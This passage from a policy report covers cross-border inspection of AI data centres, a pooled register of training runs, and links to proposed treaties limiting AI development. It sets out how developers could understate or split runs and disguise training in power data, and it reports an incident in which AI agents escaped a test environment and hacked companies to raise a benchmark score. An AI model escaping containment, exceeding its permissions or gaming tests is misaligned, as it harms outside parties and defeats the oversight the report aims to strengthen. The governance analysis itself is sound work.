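The Evaluation Network, which works on methods for testing models, can help with only part of this. Its joint tests give institutes practice in comparing results. The AI Security Institute says the network's guidance covers the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring its answers. Both can change the result, so a Canadian and a Japanese institute that chose them differently might disagree about the same model.

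Recognising another country's inspection depends more on trust in the inspector than recognising its model tests does, because an inspection is harder to repeat. If Japan doubts a Canadian test result, its institute can run the same model with the same settings, provided the developer gives it access. The institute cannot repeat last month's inspection of a Canadian building, because the operator may have moved chips or changed passwords since then. Joint visits therefore matter more for inspections than for model tests.

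Model testing and site inspection overlap when a government needs to know whether the model its institute tested is the one running at a site. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties in evaluating another country's models. An inspector could ask the operator to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the tested copy. The inspector would not need to copy the weights, but would need assurance that the operator had computed the code from the files in use.

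### One operator with five sites

Suppose a cloud company has one large site in each of five member countries: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Norway. Each government wants assurance about all five sites every year. If the governments don't accept one another's inspections, each sends a team to every site, which makes 25 inspections a year, 20 of them abroad. Accepting them reduces the total to five, because each government inspects only the site in its own country.

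The number of inspectors depends on the size of the teams. When companies leave out details of a visit, EFPIA fills in averages of 1.5 inspectors or 2.5 days for a domestic inspection, and two inspectors or five days for a foreign one. An AI data centre may have three responsible companies and 50,000 chips, so this example assumes:

- four inspectors spend five days at the site, and as many days again on preparation and the report;
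- each inspector needs two more days to travel abroad;
- with recognition, each government spends two days reading each foreign report;
- with recognition, two foreign observers join one of the five visits each year;
- a full-time inspector works 200 days a year.

| | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 25 | 5 |
| Inspections at each site | 5 | 1 |
| Inspectors' working days on inspections | 1,160 | 200 |
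| Days spent reading foreign reports | 0 | 40 |
| Days spent observing | 0 | 14 |
| Total days | 1,160 | 254 |
| Full-time inspectors | 5.8 | 1.3 |

Recognition cuts the work by 78%. If the coalition had ten such operators, it would need about 13 full-time inspectors instead of 58. That is fewer than three per country, too few to fill a team of four, so members would have good reason to share staff.

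The countries would first have to spend time building trust. If two foreign observers watched each of the five inspectorates on three seven-day visits, following the approach regulators took with MDSAP's auditing bodies, they would spend 5 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 210 days in total. A year's savings for this one operator would exceed that. But a country with a single large site inspects it only once a year, so its inspectors would need three years to complete three observed visits at home. They could qualify sooner by leading some inspections in other member countries.

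The comparison probably exaggerates the savings, because few governments would send four teams abroad every year to inspect one company. Without recognition, most would know less about the foreign sites, so the main benefit to governments may be the added information. The company benefits because it can serve all five governments without admitting five teams to each building.

### How recognition could fail

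#### A lenient inspector

If members license private inspection companies and let operators choose among them, operators have a reason to hire the least demanding one. If governments do the inspections, operators can still favour countries whose inspectors find few problems. The authority should therefore assign the inspectors, and another member's team should repeat a few randomly chosen visits.

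A lenient inspectorate would report unusually few faults. Suppose inspectors elsewhere find a serious fault on 30% of visits, but one inspectorate finds one on only two of its 40 visits. If its sites were typical and its inspectors equally strict, the chance of so few findings would be about one in 10,000. The sites might be unusually good, so the other members should re-inspect some of them before suspending recognition. In a small coalition, 40 visits could take years, so repeat visits would be more useful than statistics at first.

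Suspending recognition of an inspection should also have a practical consequence. The FDA can block imports from a factory it does not trust, but Japan cannot enter a Canadian data centre without Canada's permission. The agreement should therefore require the host country to admit a second inspection team when another member suspends recognition. Until that team reports, Japan could stop treating the site as compliant when it awards public contracts.

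#### Secrets that reach a rival's government

A Japanese official might read an inspection report on an American developer's site in Canada while Japan's government funds a competitor. To limit the risk of information reaching that competitor, inspectors could write two documents. All members would receive a short certificate listing the checks the site had passed. The full report would stay in Canada, where named foreign officials with no role in funding AI companies could read it. Canada's medical device regulator bases its decisions on MDSAP certificates and does not need the full audit reports.

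Members could also limit what foreign inspectors see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests giving them less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on technical monitoring. A competitor's bid might reveal a leak if it contained details from an inspection report. Small differences in wording between copies could help investigators find the source, and the access log would show who had read the report.

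#### Members without qualified staff

A new member may have one large site and nobody who can inspect it. Even established agencies can struggle to keep inspectors. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office published a report titled *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce*. Warning signs would include late inspections, unfilled posts and reports that repeat the operator's own documents.

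A member without its own inspectors could accept others' reports before it issues any. Cyprus joined the Common Criteria arrangement in 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts certificates but does not issue them, according to *IT Security Evaluation and Certification* by IPA, Japan's certification body. Affiliate members of MDSAP, the audit programme for medical devices, may also take on a larger role later. *Call to manufacturers* (2026), by the industry association MedTech Europe, reports that South Korea, already an affiliate, and Britain are interested in full membership. Until a host has inspectors, it would borrow a team for its own site and send trainees along.

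#### A member that owns a data centre

Governments increasingly pay for AI data centres, including the EU's planned gigafactories. A ministry that has put €1 billion into a site will not want its own inspectors to report that the site failed. It may also be tempted to treat a privately owned competitor more harshly. Another member's inspectors should therefore lead the visit to any site where the host government has a large stake, and the host should have no vote on whether to suspend recognition of that site's reports.

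Signs of the failure could include fewer findings at state-backed sites than at private ones nearby, repeated postponements of inspections, or a growing number of rooms that the host declares secret and closes to inspectors. The visiting team should record the floor area and power supply of every closed room, so that other members can see whether the exemption for a few military servers now covers most of the building.

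## Pooling compute reports into a register of training runs

An inspection covers one site, but a developer can train one model at several sites. Host countries would have to combine their records to learn how much compute a training run used in total. An international register of training runs would let them do this. No such register exists yet, but companies already send governments some of the information it would need.

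### The reports companies already make

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks for the number of operations, to two significant figures, and how the developer estimated it, but not where the training took place. Because developers plan large runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

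The Commission must also publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand further information and to fine developers (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, a law firm's publication). It could probably ask where a training run took place, but it does not routinely collect this information.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and send summaries of some risk assessments to the state. They also report serious incidents, but not training runs themselves. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an incident report includes the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. These reports are exempt from public-records requests.

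New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers will have to name their main owners and contacts and give the addresses of their headquarters and New York offices, but they will not have to list their data centres.

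Under the EU's energy-efficiency rules, operators report annually to a European database on the energy use of each data centre with at least 500 kW of computing equipment.

The United States required companies to report both training runs and computing clusters under Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, 2025). A 100 MW site with 50,000 GB200 chips would have been just over that threshold.

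| Reporting duty | Who reports | To whom | Main content | Names the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Operations and how the developer estimated them | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | The public and a state office | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations | A state office | Owners, contacts, incidents | No, only offices |
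| EU energy rules | Data centres from 500 kW | European database | Energy use | Yes, but not the models |
| US order, 2023–2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations and owners of large clusters | US government | Training runs, security, clusters | Yes, for clusters |

Suppose an American developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model at a 150 MW data centre in Sweden, then sells the model across the EU. The developer tells the Commission the number of operations but not the location. The data centre reports a single figure for its electricity use that year to the energy database. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, the run would take about 46 days and account for roughly an eighth of that figure, so nobody could identify the run from it. The two reports share no entry that would let an official connect them.

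### A record that connects the model to the site

A common record with eight entries could make the connection: the site, the operator, the customer, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours, the estimated operations, the dates and the purpose. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Like the example conditions, this record is only an illustration.

The cloud operator could fill in most of it from the site register and its own bills. The developer would have to supply the purpose and the estimate of operations, since the operator may know neither.

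Standard definitions already exist for several of the register's entries. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, uses definitions for the operations, duration and hardware of the final training run and for the company that supplied the compute. In the study, a developer that names its type of chip but not the number gets no credit for disclosing its hardware.

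The members could classify reported compute using the categories in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026): pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities; mid-training and post-training, which refine them; evaluation; experiments; the company's own use of its models; and service to customers. According to the paper, frontier developers probably track their compute carefully already, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The main difficulty would be sorting each job into a category.

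Developers could also complete much of the record early. Erben and colleagues judge that a developer knows the cluster's specification, its expected efficiency and the timetable when it commits resources to a run, usually a few days to two weeks before training begins. The draft conditions would let a developer wait to file the record until 30 days after a run passes 10^26 operations. By then, a short run might already be over. Filing a provisional record at the start and correcting it at the end would give the host more warning with little extra work.

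### How long a 100 MW site takes to pass the threshold

The Commission's guidelines offer a formula for estimating operations from hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. A GB200 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in one of its worked examples, and 40% is a slightly more cautious figure for a large run. A 100 MW site with 50,000 of these chips then performs:

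50,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second

The earlier estimate of 23 days to reach 10^26 operations assumes this speed. The run would use about 28 million chip-hours. It would take 31 days at 30% utilisation and 19 days at 50%. The site would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over two days.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and these chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A developer that trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The entry for estimated operations should therefore include the number format and utilisation used in the estimate.

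### A run split between two countries

The draft conditions count all the operations in a training run, including those performed abroad, so an honest developer would report a run that it split between two host countries. If a developer did not report such a run, neither country could discover the omission from its own records.

In the earlier example, a developer performed 6 × 10^25 operations in Norway and the same number in Canada, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Each half would take about 14 days at a 100 MW site.

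| Entry | Norwegian record | Canadian record |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 100 MW site in Norway | 100 MW site in Canada |
| Operator | Cloud company A | Cloud company B |
| Customer | Developer X | Developer X |
| Chips | 50,000 GB200 | 50,000 GB200 |
| Chip-hours | 16.7 million | 16.7 million |
| Estimated operations | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Dates | 1–14 March | 16–29 March |
| Purpose | Pre-training | Pre-training |

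If a training run uses data centres in Norway and Canada, and each country records compute equal to 60% of the threshold, only someone with both records can see that the total is 20% over it.

Neither record would exist if companies had to keep records only for runs above 10^26 operations. The members would need a lower record-keeping threshold, such as the EU's 10^25. The developer would then have to divide this run into a dozen or more parts to stay off the register.

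A cloud operator that cannot tell what its customer is computing could apply an equivalent limit in chip-hours. On GB200 chips at 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. Just under 4,000 chips would reach that limit in a month, so it would also cover large customers that only run finished models. The register would grow, but the operator could produce these entries automatically from its bills.

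Two records with the same customer do not prove a single run, because Developer X might have trained two unrelated models. The authorities could ask Developer X for digital fingerprints of the weights. If the file produced by training in Norway has the same fingerprint as the file from which training in Canada started, both records belong to the same run. Different fingerprints would not rule out a single run, because the developer could have altered the file slightly in between.

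### Matching records without revealing trade secrets

A full record would show a rival how much compute a developer is using and perhaps when to expect its next model. The hosts can find matches without exchanging full records:

1. Each national authority keeps its own records.
2. It sends a small joint office only a code for the customer's parent company, the month and the estimated operations.
3. The office adds up the operations under each code over the past 12 months.
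4. If a total passes 10^26, the office alerts the authorities that sent the entries.
5. Those authorities compare their full records and question the developer.

The authorities would have to make the codes with a shared secret key. If they derived each code from the company's name alone, anyone could do the same for the few companies that train at this scale and see which code matched. With the key, Norway and Canada would produce the same code for Developer X, and the office, which would not hold the key, could not recover the name from it. The office should send out alerts but never the full list of codes, because every authority with the key could decode it. The office's staff might still guess who the largest customers were, so they would need the same duty of secrecy as inspectors.

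Belfield suggests a similar restriction for auditors of large data centres, who would receive anonymised reports of how much the chips were used. In one version, the auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

### What outsiders can check

Pooled records are useful only if they are roughly accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on developers' own figures, and that none of the jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could cheat, by understating a run or by not declaring it.

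#### Understated runs

An authority can compare two estimates of the same run. One comes from the hardware formula. The other comes from the model itself, and for many language models it is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × tokens of training data

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which matches the combined records from Norway and Canada.

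The comparison can expose only a large lie. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a breach only if one estimate were more than ten times the other. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a reported figure of 1.2 × 10^26 could mean anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, and the authority could not be sure that the run had crossed the threshold.

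Cloud operators' bills are a second source. They show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of its training run. This check is weaker when the developer is also the operator, as when Google trains a model on its own chips, because one company then supplies both sets of figures.

#### Undeclared runs

An electricity meter outside the operator's control might reveal undeclared training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method of tracking that rhythm as its speed changes. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two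 readings a second.

They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to nearly four times as much compute.

The results are promising, but all the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. The meter also cannot identify the model or count the operations. Inspectors could best use it to check the register's "purpose" entry. If a site declares a month of inference but its power use pulses like training, they have a reason to visit.

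#### Counting on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more exact method. A secure processor beside each chip would count the operations that went into every intermediate result and attach a "receipt" to it. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers with which training began, would give the total number of operations behind the finished model. The Norwegian receipts would travel to Canada with the half-trained model and show that the run had been split. Hosts cannot rely on this method yet. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology for such end-to-end checks was not available, and that using it everywhere would take a concerted effort by governments, chipmakers and cloud companies.

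### Objections to counting operations

#### Training spread over many sites and stages

Rahman finds that developers could train large models on many small clusters connected over the internet, and recommends that governments require clusters to register based on their memory as well as their speed. The example conditions would not cover such clusters, even if members required data centres of 10 MW or more to register. The register is therefore more useful for tracing runs divided among a few large sites.

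Training in separate stages is easier to handle because the Commission counts a model's compute from pre-training through every later improvement. This includes compute used to generate private training data that the developer then discards. The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and other work that did not improve the model.

Deciding what to count is harder when one company builds on another's model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose makers skipped the most expensive stage of training by starting from a published model and training it further. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model that took 9 × 10^25. The total is over 10^26, but the addition is only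 22% of the original, which is below that threshold. A ninth entry in the record, naming the model that training started from, would let the authorities see the total.

#### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the scores. Much of the computing work is generating these attempts, which looks like inference to a cloud operator. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, so the compute used to generate attempts probably belongs in the total.

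*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no current threshold covers inference after release. It argues that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the finished model can spend longer on each answer. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds for developers were never meant to cover how customers use a model. *Beyond Training* still considers the thresholds a useful first screen.

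The register would do somewhat better than a training threshold because it would record chip-hours for every large customer. For example, if a developer's internal use of its own models grew much faster than its service to customers, that could be a sign that AI was taking over more of its research. But the register would not show whether a customer was using its chip-hours to design medicines or plan cyberattacks.

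#### A threshold that goes out of date

The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation training run would use 1.6 × 10^27 operations in two years. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models that were no longer near the frontier. But better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability while staying below the threshold.

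The researcher Sara Hooker argues that small models often outperform larger ones. In response, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with an expert body continually adjusting the threshold. The EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities, however little compute it took.

Each entry would give the number of operations used in training, so members could raise the alert threshold as training runs grow without changing the register. They could also lower the threshold and search old entries again, though only down to 10^25 operations. Authorities would have to test models to find dangerous ones trained with fewer operations than that.

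#### The largest runs may all be American

The prospective members have neither the leading developers nor the largest data centres. Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10^29 operations possible by 2030, which would take the 100 MW site about 127 years. A register that covered only the members' sites could therefore miss every leading training run.

The EU could fill part of this gap, because its notification duty applies to models sold in the EU wherever developers train them. If a developer notifies the Commission that a training run used 5 × 10^26 operations and the members' records account for 6 × 10^25, the other 4.4 × 10^26 must have taken place outside the coalition or gone unrecorded. The Commission would need a legal basis for sharing the developer's figure, since the AI Act requires it to protect confidential business information. Even with the figure, the members would know the size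 of the American part of the run but not its location, and they would learn nothing about models that developers kept out of the EU.

### Proposals for an international register

Researchers have proposed registers of chips, clusters and training runs. Belfield would begin with a chip register, in which each chip has a unique number and companies record every change of owner, subject to random audits. Erben and colleagues suggest a map of large clusters, which regulators could compile from public announcements, mandatory reports and chipmakers' records of large sales. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, which needs a registry of each data centre's workloads. The common record would be closest to this workload registry, but hosts would also need the chip register and the cluster map to check whether a site or a batch of chips was missing from it.

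The proposals differ widely on which training runs they would cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and ways of verifying them. Only four name a compute threshold. These four would prohibit training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, at 10^25 operations in two proposals and 10^22 in the third.

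*Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale use as what thousands of advanced chips can do over several months, even if the chips are in many locations. This threshold rises as hardware improves, but a company would find it harder to apply than a fixed number of operations.

A register that started at 10^25 operations could supply the records for both proposals that begin monitoring at that level. Starting at 10^22 would be a much larger task, because a single 100 MW site can perform that many operations in just over three minutes.

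## Connecting host rules to proposed international agreements

The records and inspections that host countries would create for their own purposes could also support a wider international agreement. Researchers have published detailed plans for such agreements, and in 2026 employees of the frontier developers added proposals for slowing AI development. The plans differ in how much they would require of data centres and, most of all, in what they would forbid.

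### What the proposals would require

Belfield proposes four institutions, each of which supports the others:

1. National rules would make developers give notice of their largest training runs, and later obtain approval for them and admit auditors to data centres.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI.
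3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
4. A joint project by the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs.

The agency would grow out of the Evaluation Network. Belfield proposes that the network's members test models together, agree on standards, monitor compliance remotely and, in the last phase, try out inspections of data centres. Host countries would instead begin with inspections, because they have authority over the buildings but little over the models run in them.

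The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has proposed a stricter plan. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the example conditions, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A 100 MW site with 50,000 GB200 chips would reach the prohibited level in less than six hours.

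The MIRI draft also limits where chips can be. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Measured by total processing performance, the limit equals about six GB200 chips, so one 72-chip rack would need monitoring. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster of that size would be a poor way to break the ban. But the same chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a small unapproved run could still escape notice.

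The draft would also restrict some algorithm research, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, a developer could achieve with roughly 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave the regulation of data centres and developers to national governments. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation met a common minimum, much as international bodies already do for aviation and shipping. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialised chips to them. A country might have to enforce both measures to keep its own certificate, so a government that failed to do so would risk its own access to markets. The proposal sets no rules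 for individual sites, though it recommends exploring a registry of who owns AI chips.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, makes a more limited request, that the US government help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter later passed 1,300 signatories, according to IFP, an American think tank. Its central request mentions no duty for data centres.

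Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding limits but rejects a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, adds that government could block a training run and that Amodei also intends the principles for laws outside the United States.

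In September 2026 Amodei suggested pacing development by either limiting the compute used for research into new capabilities or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. Parekh reports that by November Amodei preferred blocking models. This change matters to hosts because a compute limit would have made data centre records central to enforcement. Evaluators need access to a model to measure its capabilities, and a count of chips helps them very little.

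### Which parts the example conditions supply

An agreement to limit training would need six parts. The table compares the most demanding version of each part with the example conditions and their draft wording.

| Part | Most demanding version | Example conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site list | Every place with more than 16 H100-equivalents (MIRI draft) | Sites above 100 MW in member countries | Supplied for large sites only |
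| Chip inventory | A unique number for each chip and a record of every owner (Belfield) | The number of chips of each type | Weaker form |
| Run reports | Approval before a run passes 10^22 operations (MIRI draft) | A report within 30 days of passing 10^26 | Weaker form |
| Inspectors | Continuing physical access to the chips (MIRI draft) | One visit a year | Weaker form |
| Limits on training | A ban above 10^24 operations (MIRI draft) | None | Left out |
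| Penalties | Sanctions on countries and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects (MIRI draft) | Action against a company, up to disconnecting its site | Weaker form |

Hosts could strengthen the chip inventory at little cost. Belfield thinks an international registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None has its headquarters in a likely member country, so the coalition would have to start by recording the serial numbers of chips already in its data centres. If the six companies later reported their sales, officials could compare the two lists to look for missing chips.

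Strengthening inspections would be much more expensive. The MIRI draft calls for continuing access because current chips cannot provide reliable proof of how their owners use them. If continuing access meant keeping one inspector on site around the clock, each data centre would need five or six full-time staff, whereas an annual visit would take a fifth of one inspector's year.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed outside testing for models above a compute threshold (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). A testing agency could use the hosts' reports on training runs to find models that had passed the threshold. But the reports would come too late for the MIRI draft, which requires approval before training starts.

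Under the common host rules, a host can disconnect a company that refuses an inspection, and members can stop recognising a lax inspectorate's reports. A treaty that limited training would need stronger penalties of a different kind, because a government might break it to gain a military advantage.

Two of the example conditions, on protecting model weights and reporting incidents, fall outside the six parts but match the proposals. Belfield would gradually tighten rules on protecting model weights, and wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reliably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees from stealing them. Amodei wants developers to disclose serious incidents. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could make the hosts' 72-hour reports useful outside the coalition.

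### The case for starting with hosts

Even ambitious proposals for international agreements can start with limited steps. The MIRI draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others over time. They add that such a group could make a broad agreement easier to reach, because its members would have an alternative if the wider talks failed. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify agreements.

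Enforcing host rules would produce experience that treaty drafters lack. If ten cloud operators each had five large sites in member countries, inspectors would make 150 visits in three years. They would learn how often chip counts disagree with the register, how long a proper check takes, and which records companies resist showing. Scher and the other MIRI researchers say many of the numbers in their draft agreement are guesses that need further study.

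A common data format would also save an international agency time. If Canada, Japan and France already described chips, operations and customers in the same way, the agency could combine their records on its first day. Otherwise, it would first have to work out whether a "site" in one country meant the same as a "facility" in another.

This case depends on what a later agreement regulates. Belfield's institutions and the MIRI draft both rely on knowing where chips are and how companies use them, so they could reuse much of the hosts' work. An agreement based on Amodei's capability thresholds could reuse much less of it, because inspectors who had spent three years counting chips would not have learned from that work how to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

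### Euratom and the IAEA

European nuclear inspection is the closest precedent for a regional system that later joined a global one. Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose treaty took effect in 1958, a year after the IAEA began. Article 81 gives Euratom's inspectors access to places, records and people involved with nuclear material, so they can check whether anyone has diverted it from its declared use.

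The NPT took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. It let them make the necessary agreements "either individually or together with other States". Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed a joint agreement with the IAEA in 1973, which took effect in 1977. Euratom kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA uses their accounts and findings but can also take its own measurements. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share more equipment and cut duplicated work.

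Hosts could aim for a similar arrangement, in which their inspectors continued to count chips and an international agency rechecked some of the results. China might well object that Canada and Japan inspecting each other's data centres amounts to self-inspection by a group of allies, as the Soviet Union complained about Euratom. The IAEA's right to make independent checks helped to answer the Soviet complaint. Hosts could prepare by keeping the detailed results of every inspection as well as the certificates, so that outsiders could verify their work.

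The two cases differ in important ways:

- Washington supported Euratom. In 1958 it agreed to supply the organisation with nuclear fuel and let it run its own controls. The hosts cannot count on similar help.
- Euratom's inspectors work for a European institution with direct legal power over companies. The hosts' inspectors would work for national governments, at least at first.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the accounts. A chip keeps no lasting trace of last month's work unless someone has recorded it.
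- The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the NPT, whereas Washington and Beijing have no comparable agreement on AI.

The link between Euratom and the IAEA took 19 years to complete. Belfield notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. AI hardware changes too quickly for hosts to plan on that timetable. Euratom shows that a regional inspectorate can become part of a global system without closing down, but the global system came from the superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, an interest that Euratom did not create.

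### Readiness for a crisis

Governments sometimes accept measures after a disaster that they had refused before it. In March 2026 Chatham House described how a crisis could lead to international AI rules. After such a crisis, host countries that already had trained inspectors and a working register could propose their arrangements while other governments were still looking for a plan.

Events later that year provided a partial test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and that the industry might have to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter appeared a week later.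 In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons to slow progress.

The political result was weaker. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

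Ten weeks is far too short to build an inspectorate. The FDA and its European partners needed about five years to qualify one another's medicine inspectors. If a future crisis leaves governments only about ten weeks, they will have to use whatever procedures already exist.

The same events also weaken the argument, because the shock changed minds inside the companies more than policy in Washington. A tested inspection scheme in Canada might not have affected the accord. After a worse incident, governments might prefer to take control of their own developers and keep the details secret. Preparation makes a good agreement possible in a crisis, but it does not guarantee that governments will want one.

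### Four objections

#### Most of the chips are in the United States and China

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a pause would work only if well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, which in practice requires both the United States and China to take part. The host countries cannot make up for the absence of either.

Common host rules could still matter after the United States and China reached a deal. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. Data centres in France, Canada or Japan would then be obvious places to continue development. A coalition that already had a register of sites with 50,000 chips could apply the new limits quickly,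 because it would not first have to find those sites.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it may be good to start with American rules and expand them internationally later. They expect slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. On this view, host rules are useful preparation for international rules but do little to bring them about.

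#### Reporting is not restraint

Under the example conditions, hosts would learn about a dangerous training run but have no power to stop it. Officials might also come to treat a complete set of reports as proof of safety. The records do make it possible to enforce a limit on computing operations, since enforcement requires counting them, but hosts should not claim that the register itself restrains training.

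Members could add a standby clause:

*If the members join an international agreement that limits training, no registered site may host a training run beyond that limit.*

Each parliament would approve this power in advance, which could save a year or more of lawmaking after a crisis. But the clause would alarm developers and the US government more than any of the five conditions would, so members might keep it as an agreed draft until a wider agreement was close.

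Hosts would be unable to observe some forms of restraint. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of Amodei's speed limit, under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. The 14-day waits would then add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days proposed for legislation would add 12 to 18 months. Host records might show how many chip-hours a developer spent on experiments during a wait, but not which model had designed them. An evaluator inside the company would have a better chance of finding out.

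#### Training could move to unregulated countries

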